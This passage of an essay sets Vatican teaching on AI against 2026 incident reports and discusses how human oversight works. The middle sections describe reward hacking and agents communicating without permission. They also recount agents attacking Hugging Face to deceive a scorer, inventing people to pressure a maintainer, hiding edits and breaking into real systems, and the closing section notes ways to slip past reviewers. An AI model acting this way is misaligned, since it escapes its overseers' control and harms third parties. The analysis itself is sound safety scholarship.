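Leo may distrust speculation. He warns in paragraph 98 of the encyclical that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and popes write encyclicals to last. In *How the Pope took on AI*, Rowlands, a political theologian at Durham University who was asked to help launch the encyclical (Rowlands 2026, *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology*), places the text closest to a "prudential middle" among competing views of the technology. Some readers count this restraint as a strength. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises Leo's message as free of "apocalyptic doomerism".

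But Leo avoided only some speculation. He spends several paragraphs on transhumanism and posthumanism, including the idea of merging human beings with machines. He could say that he was criticising beliefs people hold today, whether or not the technology ever works. The same reasoning would apply to the pursuit of superintelligence, which also has supporters today and far more money behind it.

A second possible explanation is that Leo is concerned about people who are suffering now. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a critical review, describes him as aiming at "real and present dangers". He writes about the badly paid workers who label data, and about people whom an algorithm has refused a benefit or a job. Few technology companies ask these people for their opinion. This explains what Leo included better than what he left out, because he also discusses mass unemployment,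 which is mostly a forecast, and because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the poor too.

The encyclical's genre may explain more. Sister Susan Francois, a leader of a Catholic religious congregation, told The Verge (*Pope AI encyclical tech industry reactions*, 2026) that the encyclical is "not about AI" but about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told The Verge that it was more a call to arms than a set of marching orders. The Catholic experts in National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026) praised Leo for judging AI by the principles of social teaching, such as solidarity and the common good.

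Social teaching addresses some threats to everyone's survival. John XXIII wrote about nuclear war in *Pacem in terris* in 1963, and Leo discusses nuclear weapons too. But people pose those threats to each other. The principles of social teaching cover what workers, owners, families and states owe one another, and they offer little guidance about a system that nobody is directing. An author could work through these principles in order and never come to misalignment, even without having decided that it was impossible.

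Ignorance is a weaker explanation. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz imagines the drafters as kindly, cloistered officials who were unlikely to expect AGI. That may be true of some, but other Vatican officials had already written about AGI twice. Father Paolo Benanti, who advised Francis on AI, had also warned in Transformer that superintelligence must not be developed without sufficient oversight.

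Genre and caution seem to explain most of the silence about AGI. Häggström's explanation could still be partly right, because a drafter who privately thought AGI was a category mistake would gladly have left it to others.

### What could settle it

Later Vatican texts may help show which of these explanations is right. Spadaro reports that Leo set up a commission on AI, made up of seven Vatican institutions, the day after signing the encyclical. Its reports need not follow the form of social teaching. If its members write about loss of control while repeating that machines do not understand, then genre mattered and the denial was no obstacle. If they take up the subject only as evidence accumulates that AI agents act without permission, distrust of speculation becomes the better explanation. If they stay silent despite such evidence and cite paragraph 99 as the reason, then Häggström's explanation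 is correct.

A journalist could get an answer sooner by asking Pope Leo whether a machine that understands nothing could escape human control. If he said no, he would be accepting the inference his critics suspect him of making. If he said yes, they would need another explanation for the omission.

The drafts would be even better evidence, especially if they included a deleted passage on AGI and the reason for deleting it. Historians may have to wait a long time to see them, since the Vatican opened the papers of Pius XII only in 2020, 62 years after his death.

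## Do AI systems pursue only the goals people give them?

A machine that understands nothing might still be fairly safe if it pursued only the goals people gave it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* states that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Since then, AI developers and outside testers have published a good deal of evidence on this question, much of it from tests that went wrong.

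### Intended, measured and pursued goals

"Goal" can mean three things here. The *intended* goal is what a person wants from the system. The *measured* goal is what the developers score during training, because a computer can only adjust a model towards something expressed as a number. The *pursued* goal is what the trained system's behaviour tends towards, including in situations that never came up in training.

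Suppose a developer is training a coding agent, and one of its tasks is to write a program that calculates delivery charges for an online shop. She has no time to read every program, so she scores each one by the share of 50 tests it passes. One attempt contains rules for calculating the charges but gets the charges for islands wrong, so it passes 46 tests and scores 0.92. Another attempt contains no such rules, because the agent found the file with the tests and copied the 50 expected answers. It passes every test and scores 1.00.

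The shop then receives 10,000 orders. If the tests were typical, the first program calculates the delivery charge correctly for about 9,200 of them. The second program, which earned the agent a full score, is right only when an order matches one of the fifty tests, which might happen 100 times.

Training reinforces behaviour that raises the score. Suppose the agent practises on 1,000 such tasks and can read the test file in 100 of them. If it always works honestly, it scores 920 points. If it works honestly on 900 tasks and copies the answers on the other 100, it scores 828 + 100 = 928. The difference is less than one per cent, but training adjusts the model many times and favours copying each time, so the agent is likely to develop a habit of looking for the file.

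The developer cannot easily tell from the scores whether her agent is now trying to write working programs, to pass tests, or to produce whatever it expects a checker to accept. All three lead to the same behaviour on the 900 tasks without a readable file. She will see a difference only when a shortcut becomes available or the checking changes, and by then she may have sold the agent to the shop.

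Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system scores well on the measured goal in a way that defeats the intended one. In 2025 tests by the non-profit METR, OpenAI's model o3 behaved much like the system in the delivery example. When asked to make a program run faster, it found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it.

A system can also learn a goal other than the one rewarded in training. Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. They rewarded the program only for getting the coin, but when they moved the coin, it mostly ran to the right-hand end anyway.

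Whether the dicasteries' claim is true depends on what "assigned" means. If the assigned goal is the one people intend, the delivery program is a counterexample. If it is the one they measure, the delivery program fits the claim but CoinRun does not. In a weaker sense, a goal is assigned if it can be traced back to something a person told the system to do, and neither example contradicts the claim read that way.

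### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis.

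OpenAI was testing the agents on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The instructions warned that any other method would count as a failure. The ExploitGym paper estimates that for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, the specified weakness cannot be used to break in. Many agents therefore had an impossible task, which nobody had intended.

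OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

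Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into their targets. They hesitated to submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive this scorer. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, and its main motive seemed to be finding out how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

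METR also had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have more than one motive.

As far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag. The agents were therefore not pursuing the intended goal, an honest test of how well they could exploit a given weakness. They were not pursuing the measured goal very well either, since they already had what they needed to meet it. Hundreds of them spent days trying to satisfy a scorer that apparently did not exist, and it is hard to identify anyone who gave them that goal.

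Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. One still had a very large budget left when others asked it to end its run early so they could learn more about the scorer. It believed the scorer would reject its work anyway, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." No one at OpenAI had asked these agents to form a group, but one researcher told METR that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. If that explains the behavior, the developers rewarded cooperation in one setting and then got it in another where they wanted the agents isolated, which would be the CoinRun pattern on a larger scale.

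The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The agents kept some of the restraints their developers wanted. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another, which had gained access to an email account, asked the group whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. It complied when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access. The veto was inconsistent with the break-in already under way, but it suggests that training had instilled some of the intended limits and not others.

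The figures on motive are rough. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes. Some of the attackers ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the copies it used had misled it. METR also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The dicasteries had blamed the weakening of human control on AI systems learning independently. The attack is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

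### The British tests and Anthropic's disclosure

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a smaller case from the same month. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

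Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

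AISI's explanation partly supports the dicasteries. The agent was trying to complete the exercise, so people had set its ultimate goal, but it found deception as a means to that goal on its own. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The remaining case comes from the developer Anthropic, which reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and a different victim. In all three, the prompt wrongly said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic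 and a company that helped with the tests.

| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
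| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The computers showed a date in 2026, which was the actual year, but Mythos 5 took it as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

All three models had the same kind of assignment, to find a hidden piece of data, but they reacted differently when it led them somewhere it should not have. A model's behavior apparently depended on its training as well as on the instructions people gave it. Anthropic notes that only the newest model stopped, but warns against drawing firm conclusions because this was not a controlled comparison.

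After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading companies did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results.

### Programs that communicate with each other

In the full G7 address that the Holy See Press Office published in June 2024, Pope Francis thought it highly likely that AI programs would soon be able to communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. About two years later, the agents at OpenAI did this fairly literally, exchanging messages without a person passing them on so that they could get better scores.

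The agents were also quite good at working together. One agent with an impossible task wrote up its findings for another that had the same task and more time, and the second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents signed important messages cryptographically so that the rest could check who had sent them. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed alone. Something similar happened on a small scale in AISI's tests, where one agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used its accounts.

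Francis's prediction was safe if he meant only that programs would exchange information, because they have done that since the first computer networks. He may have been thinking of systems that companies would design to work together, which also exist. He did not say that programs might communicate when their operators were trying to keep them apart. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July before restarting its tests, but by 8 July the new agents had again begun communicating without permission.

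The part about performance came true only partly. The agents got better at working together and at making their results look legitimate, but METR did not see them find a general way to fool the scorer. They left notes that other agents could read, but this did not change the models themselves, as training would. If Francis expected programs to retrain each other, the events of July are not an example.

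Francis gave this prediction as another reason to doubt that users and programmers would fully control the good use of advanced AI, and the events support him well on that point. OpenAI's staff chose the task, wrote the instructions and decided that each agent should work alone, but the agents made contact with each other, which helped turn a test into an attack on another company.

### How much of this was human error?

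People made mistakes in all three cases. OpenAI used a benchmark that contained impossible tasks. Anthropic and its partner left an internet connection open without knowing it. AISI opened the connection on purpose and did not watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, it gave the agent a faulty prompt that made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules. The testers had also switched off filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions of these models, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found.

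Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents is the best available defence of the dicasteries' claim. The company found no sign that any of the models was pursuing "a goal of its own". The models carried out the test's task, mostly acting on the false premise that nothing around them was real. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

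The view that AI systems pursue only the goals people give them is reasonable for some of the runs. If a security firm hires a locksmith to break into an empty show house but gives him the wrong address, he may drill out the lock of somebody's home. He has then pursued exactly the goal he was given, and the firm is to blame. Much of what Mythos 5 and the research model did looks like this.

That view is less reasonable for Opus 4.7, which noticed signs that its surroundings were real and continued anyway. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

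Human error explains how the agents had the opportunity, but it explains less well why they took it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. The agents at OpenAI had clear instructions about which method to use, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules.

Developers' own assessments are less alarming than a list of incidents suggests. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low in a September 2026 report. This is consistent with the evidence above, because a model can sometimes pursue the wrong goal and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it lacks the ability or access. The incidents are also the worst cases selected from a very large number of runs, nearly all of which went as planned. A company's assessment of its own product deserves some scepticism,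 though Anthropic had found and published three incidents that at least two of the victims had not noticed.

### What remains of the tool view

The dicasteries' claim still holds in the weak sense, because every episode began with a human instruction. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get information about a scorer, and they sought that information because OpenAI had told them to capture a flag. The word "ultimately" in paragraph 45 suggests tracing goals back in this way.

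But the claim would also have been true in the weak sense if the agents had done something much worse, such as emptying a bank account to rent more computers for their research, because that too would have started with the instruction to capture a flag. In this sense the claim is true of almost anything a system might do, so it offers no reassurance about what a system will do next.

The tool view's account of responsibility still applies. OpenAI chose the benchmark and launched the agents. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is close to what the dicasteries ask of people who delegate power to machines.

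The claim that machines have no ends of their own also mostly holds. None of the three reports describes a system pursuing a goal unrelated to its task. The closest case is that agents helped each other at the expense of their own scores, which may have come from training in teamwork. The reports don't support the expectation that AI will rebel out of resentment or pride.

These tests show that people who treat AI as a tool can't assume that good purposes will lead to good results. The people who ran the tests had a good purpose, which was to learn how dangerous the models were. They made mistakes, but they did not ask for fake identities or an attack on another company. The dicasteries have their own reason to find this troubling, since they hold that means matter morally as well as ends, and people who use an autonomous agent leave much of the choice of means to it. If an employer asks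 her bookkeeper to make the accounts balance and later learns that he forged the invoices, the fact that she set the goal is little reassurance.

The dicasteries also consider it essential to identify the objectives given to AI systems. OpenAI wrote its agents' instructions, so it could have listed those objectives on the first day. Identifying the objectives the agents were actually pursuing was much harder. METR needed six days and roughly $400,000 worth of computing to analyze a single week of activity, and it calls its answers preliminary.

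## Can human control, as the documents describe it, prevent loss of control?

The remedies in the Vatican texts mostly rely on people who can follow what a machine is doing and step in when it goes wrong. How well these remedies work therefore depends on how much time and information those people have.

### The remedies in the texts

Between 2020 and 2025, the popes and dicasteries proposed five main remedies:

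- A person keeps the final decision. Francis wrote for the G7 that decision-making must always be left to human beings. In paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican applies this to medicine, where doctors should never delegate decisions about treatment to AI.
- Someone is accountable for the use of AI at each stage of a decision.
- AI systems are transparent, secure and robust.
- The law holds organisations to account. In the peace message, Pope Francis wanted producers, deployers and government authorities to bear clear legal responsibility when AI manipulates people.
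- States adopt a binding treaty.

In the last section of the peace message, Francis urged states to adopt a treaty regulating the "development and use" of AI. Because it would cover development, the treaty could apply before anyone switches a system on. He wanted international organisations to coordinate its enforcement and negotiators to listen to the poor and powerless. He did not propose specific prohibitions or a way to check whether states comply.

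The remedies suit the three meanings of losing control unequally:

| Remedy | Delegated decisions | Control of people through AI | Loss of control over a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human decision | Helps if the person has time and grounds to disagree | Helps little, since the owner is the one deciding | Helps only while the system waits for approval |
| Accountability | Gives the applicant someone to complain to | Helps where courts can reach the owner | Encourages care beforehand and compensation afterwards |
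| Transparency and robustness | Lets an official question a result | Shows users what a ranking favours | Helps if engineers can achieve it |
| Law | Can guarantee a hearing before a person | Probably the best remedy | Could require limits and a tested way of stopping |
| Treaty | Helps little | Restrains states, and firms that move abroad | Could restrict what anyone builds |

A law or treaty could do more for the shopkeeper than accountability could, but the popes and dicasteries wrote little about what such a law or treaty should require for a system that no longer follows instructions.

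### Requests at the United Nations

Holy See diplomats took the same ideas to the United Nations. In 2024, according to Fox News, the Holy See's permanent observer repeated Francis's words about a space for human control. Christian (2025), in *Holy See warns global nuclear disarmament, AI regulation 'imperative' at UN*, reported that Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, the observer in New York, called for nuclear disarmament and AI regulation on 8 April 2025. A month later, Caccia (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, told a forum on technology and development that AI could be an extraordinary tool, but that relying on it exclusively, without checks and balances, could damage social relations and increase inequality.

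The diplomats' most specific requests were about weapons. In a statement to the Security Council dated 25 September 2025, the Holy See (2025) supported an immediate moratorium on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted a legally binding instrument to keep decisions over life and death under "meaningful human control". A moratorium is useful because states can begin one before they agree on the details of a treaty.

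The Holy See also warned the Council that putting AI into nuclear command and control brings "new unknown risks", and mentioned the possibility of miscalculation. A machine can miscalculate even when nobody misuses it, so this warning covers more than the malicious individuals whom the dicasteries had considered the more pressing danger in January.

The diplomats have a good historical argument for keeping a person in command. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported a false alarm, and he was right. But he had only minutes to decide, and a commander advised by a faster and more persuasive machine may have less time and less reason to doubt it.

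### Vatican City's own rules

Vatican City also has its own AI rules as a state. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (guidelines on AI) are dated 16 December 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply to the Governorate, which runs the state, and to its courts, staff and suppliers.

Several articles turn the general remedies into duties. Health officials must periodically check and update the AI systems they use, and tell patients about them. The Governorate needs a report on the likely impact of AI before using it in administrative procedures, and another on the actual impact six months after the new rules take effect. A commission of five officials gives opinions on proposed systems, monitors those in use, warns the government of potential risks and reports twice a year. Vatican City State has since announced the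 commission's members. These duties are more practical than anything in the Rome Call, because they require particular people to check the systems after installation.

The guidelines also include the rule that "final decisions must always be made by humans", as the Governorate of Vatican City State summarises it in *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*. Under article 10 of the guidelines, the person who uses AI in an administrative procedure remains *l'unica responsabile*, the only one responsible for the result.

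That rule prevents excuses, but it could be hard on a clerk who is misled by a faulty program from an outside supplier, because he alone answers for the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", since he absorbs the blame for a system he barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The dicasteries' request for accountability at every stage is fairer, because it also covers the people who built and bought the program.

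The commission's guidelines define an AI system as one that works with varying autonomy, may adapt after release and serves "explicit or implicit" objectives. This wording follows the European Union's AI Act almost exactly, so it probably reflects good legal drafting more than a Vatican theory of machines. It still matters for loss of control, because an implicit objective is one that nobody wrote down. *Antiqua et nova*, published six weeks later, says instead that systems ultimately pursue goals people assigned.

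The definition of risk is less helpful because it covers only uses of data that create a *high probability* of harm. It would exclude an unlikely disaster, however large, and loss of control is usually a danger of this sort. The guidelines also do not require anyone to keep a working means of stopping a system, although article 13 leaves security to a separate regulation, which could add that requirement.

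### The judge and the risk score

In the written G7 address, Francis described a judge who has to decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of his sentence at home. A program predicts whether the prisoner will commit the same crime again, using the type of offence, his behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment. It may also have access to his ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Francis feared that an old parking fine could count against the prisoner, and that the judge might in practice give a machine "the last word" on the prisoner's future.

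A final human decision can do a lot of good here. The score has no effect until the judge signs an order. She considers one prisoner at a time, can ask his lawyer about the fine, and can postpone the hearing if something seems wrong. If she makes a mistake, an appeal court may correct it. She can also consider facts the program has no category for, such as the prisoner's reconciliation with his brother, who has offered him a job.

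The benefit disappears if the judge signs whatever the program recommends. Research gives some reason to worry about this, though judges seem to defer to programs less than Francis feared.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All of them could see the scan and were free to disagree with the suggestion. The experiment was small and used invented advice, and hospitals may train people to be more sceptical, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half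 of the scans when the suggestion was wrong.

Judges in Virginia behaved differently when the state began giving them risk scores for sentencing in felony cases, according to Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). The scores did influence the judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and they were consistently lenient with young defendants, whom the scores rated as likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, which they attribute partly to this leniency.

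Francis could call the judges' leniency toward young defendants a success of human oversight, although someone who cares only about prediction will call it a failure. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old, and the judges were weighing blame as well as risk. Francis distinguished this kind of practical judgment from a machine's choice.

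Keeping a person in charge may make decisions less accurate as machines improve. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. A court or hospital that looks only at accuracy will be tempted to remove the person, but Francis's argument from dignity gives it a reason not to.

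Vatican City solved the judge's problem more radically. Article 12 of the guidelines allows its courts to use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to research the law. Only the magistrate may interpret the law, weigh the facts and evidence, and adopt measures. On a plain reading, this excludes the risk score, so a judge doesn't need to be unusually strong-minded to avoid deferring to it. Few courts will copy the rule, though, because a court with thousands of prisoners to assess has more to gain from the software than Vatican City has.

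### The agent and the reviewer

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to order goods, pay suppliers, answer messages and adjust prices. The agent takes 20,000 actions a day, or about one every four seconds. An employee who spends two minutes reviewing each action can review 200 in a workday of nearly seven hours, so the company would need a hundred such employees to review everything.

If she picks her 200 at random and *b* of the day's actions are harmful, the chance that she reads at least one harmful action is about 1 − 0.99^*b*:

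| Harmful actions in a day | Chance that she reads at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |

Random checks work well for recurring errors. If the bank's mortgage program wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty, a sample of 200 decisions will contain about ten wrong refusals, and a careful officer should notice a pattern. But random checks are likely to miss a single serious act. If the wholesaler's agent does one harmful thing a day, the reviewer will take about a hundred days on average to find one. Anthropic found six runs with real break-ins among 141,006. A reviewer who read a random one per cent of those runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six.

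Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if she recognises a harmful action when she reads it and the agent behaves the same whether or not she is looking. The experienced radiologists caught the error less than half the time when a machine had suggested the wrong answer. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI put great effort into working out what a checker would examine. An agent that could tell which actions the reviewer would read could keep harmful ones out of those 200.

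The two cases also differ in timing. The judge acts before the prisoner leaves, but if the reviewer checks a payment after the agent makes it, the money has already gone. If the agent has to wait for her approval, it can't take 19,800 actions a day, and the company loses its reason for using an agent. Its managers will probably tell her to approve actions faster.

The company could still truthfully say that a human has the final decision, because she has the authority to forbid any action, and it could name her as the person responsible. Both remedies would be in place, but the agent would be almost unsupervised.

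Suppose instead that the company's software blocks any payment above $500, and any attempt to start another program, until a person approves it. If that leaves 150 actions a day, the reviewer can read each one and judge it before deciding. The same rule would have helped the shopkeeper, whose agent would have needed approval before setting up its second process.

This arrangement has gaps too. An agent could do great damage by making many $499 payments, and the spies who used Claude in 2025 got past its safeguards by dividing an attack into steps that each looked harmless. The company could have a second AI system read everything and pass suspicious actions to the reviewer. That would probably catch more than she could alone, but her control would then depend on another system that she cannot fully check.

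Human control over a fast agent depends mostly on what people decide before it starts: what it can access, which actions must wait for human approval, and whether someone can cut it off in a way it cannot block. The European Commission and the OECD had asked for some of these measures. Among the Vatican's remedies, robustness and regulation come closest to them, but neither the popes nor the dicasteries explained that a final human decision needs such preparation to work.

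### Two appeals from 2025

Some people close to the Vatican asked for more. On 12 and 13 September 2025, the World Meeting on Human Fraternity brought Nobel laureates, scientists and celebrities to Rome. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025) describes the meeting as a Vatican-sponsored event with a roundtable on AI. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2025) welcomed the participants and named four organisers, including St Peter's Basilica and the Fratelli Tutti Foundation.

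According to *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (leggezero, 2025), AI experts drafted an appeal for the occasion, *Fraternity in the age of AI*. It describes AI as a tool but draws a stricter conclusion than the Vatican did. AI must be "a tool, not an authority", and building uncontrollable systems or delegating too many decisions is "morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited". The signatories apply this principle to superintelligence. In another copy of the appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, they also ask for a binding treaty, as Francis had, and specify some of what it should contain, including red lines and an independent oversight body with powers of enforcement.

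The second appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Father Paolo Benanti signed it. Time magazine named him that day among more than 700 signatories and described him as an adviser to the pope.

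Neither appeal is a Vatican document. Hosting a meeting does not make its participants' text Church teaching, and Benanti signed only for himself. The appeals do show that people whom the Vatican consults or invites can call AI a tool and still want a law against systems that nobody can control. The same is true of a later declaration, which more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates signed in Rome on 16 July 2026. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* reports that the signatories took inspiration from the encyclical and called for disarming the AI and nuclear arms races.

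### Principles and technical means

A Catholic might object that all this asks the Church for a solution, when its role is to supply principles and that of engineers and legislators is to find the means. The dicasteries took this position in *Antiqua et nova*, where they offered ethical reflections and wanted users, companies, governments and international bodies each to act "at their proper levels". The position also has authoritative support in paragraph 20 of the encyclical, which M-A-D's *MAGNIFICAnatomy* reproduces with annotations. There Leo quotes the Second Vatican Council on the autonomy of earthly affairs, the principle that created things and societies have their own laws, which people have to learn by studying them.

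In two 2026 statements, the Holy See supported scientific assessment and governance of AI without attempting to do the scientists' work. In June, it welcomed the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI and its task of giving evidence-based assessments, because new technologies are not yet fully predictable (Holy See, 2026). In July, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero asked for robust governance and accountability at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (de Carvalho, 2026, in *Holy See*).

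This reply is convincing as far as engineering goes. If the dicasteries had explained in January 2025 how to isolate an AI agent from the internet, they would probably have got it wrong, and the advice would be out of date by now. Readers shouldn't expect a note for parents and pastors to cover technical details such as which permissions a purchasing program should have.

It is less convincing as a defence of the principles themselves. "Do not give a machine a power that you cannot take back" requires no knowledge of neural networks. It is a moral rule of the same kind as Francis's ban on machines that choose to kill, and the signatories of the September appeal put a very similar one into a single sentence. The dicasteries came close when they wrote that people remain responsible for the power they delegate, but they did not add that people must therefore keep the means of taking it back.

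The Vatican has also given detailed instructions in some cases. Article 7 of the Vatican City guidelines requires staff to mark AI-generated content with the letters "IA", which is at least as technical as a requirement to test the off switch would have been.

The choice of principle matters most when engineers have no reliable way to keep an AI agent under human control. In that case, a company would have to keep its agent off the market under a rule against delegating what people cannot take back, but could release it under a rule that a person must have the final decision, as long as it hired someone to review one in every hundred actions.
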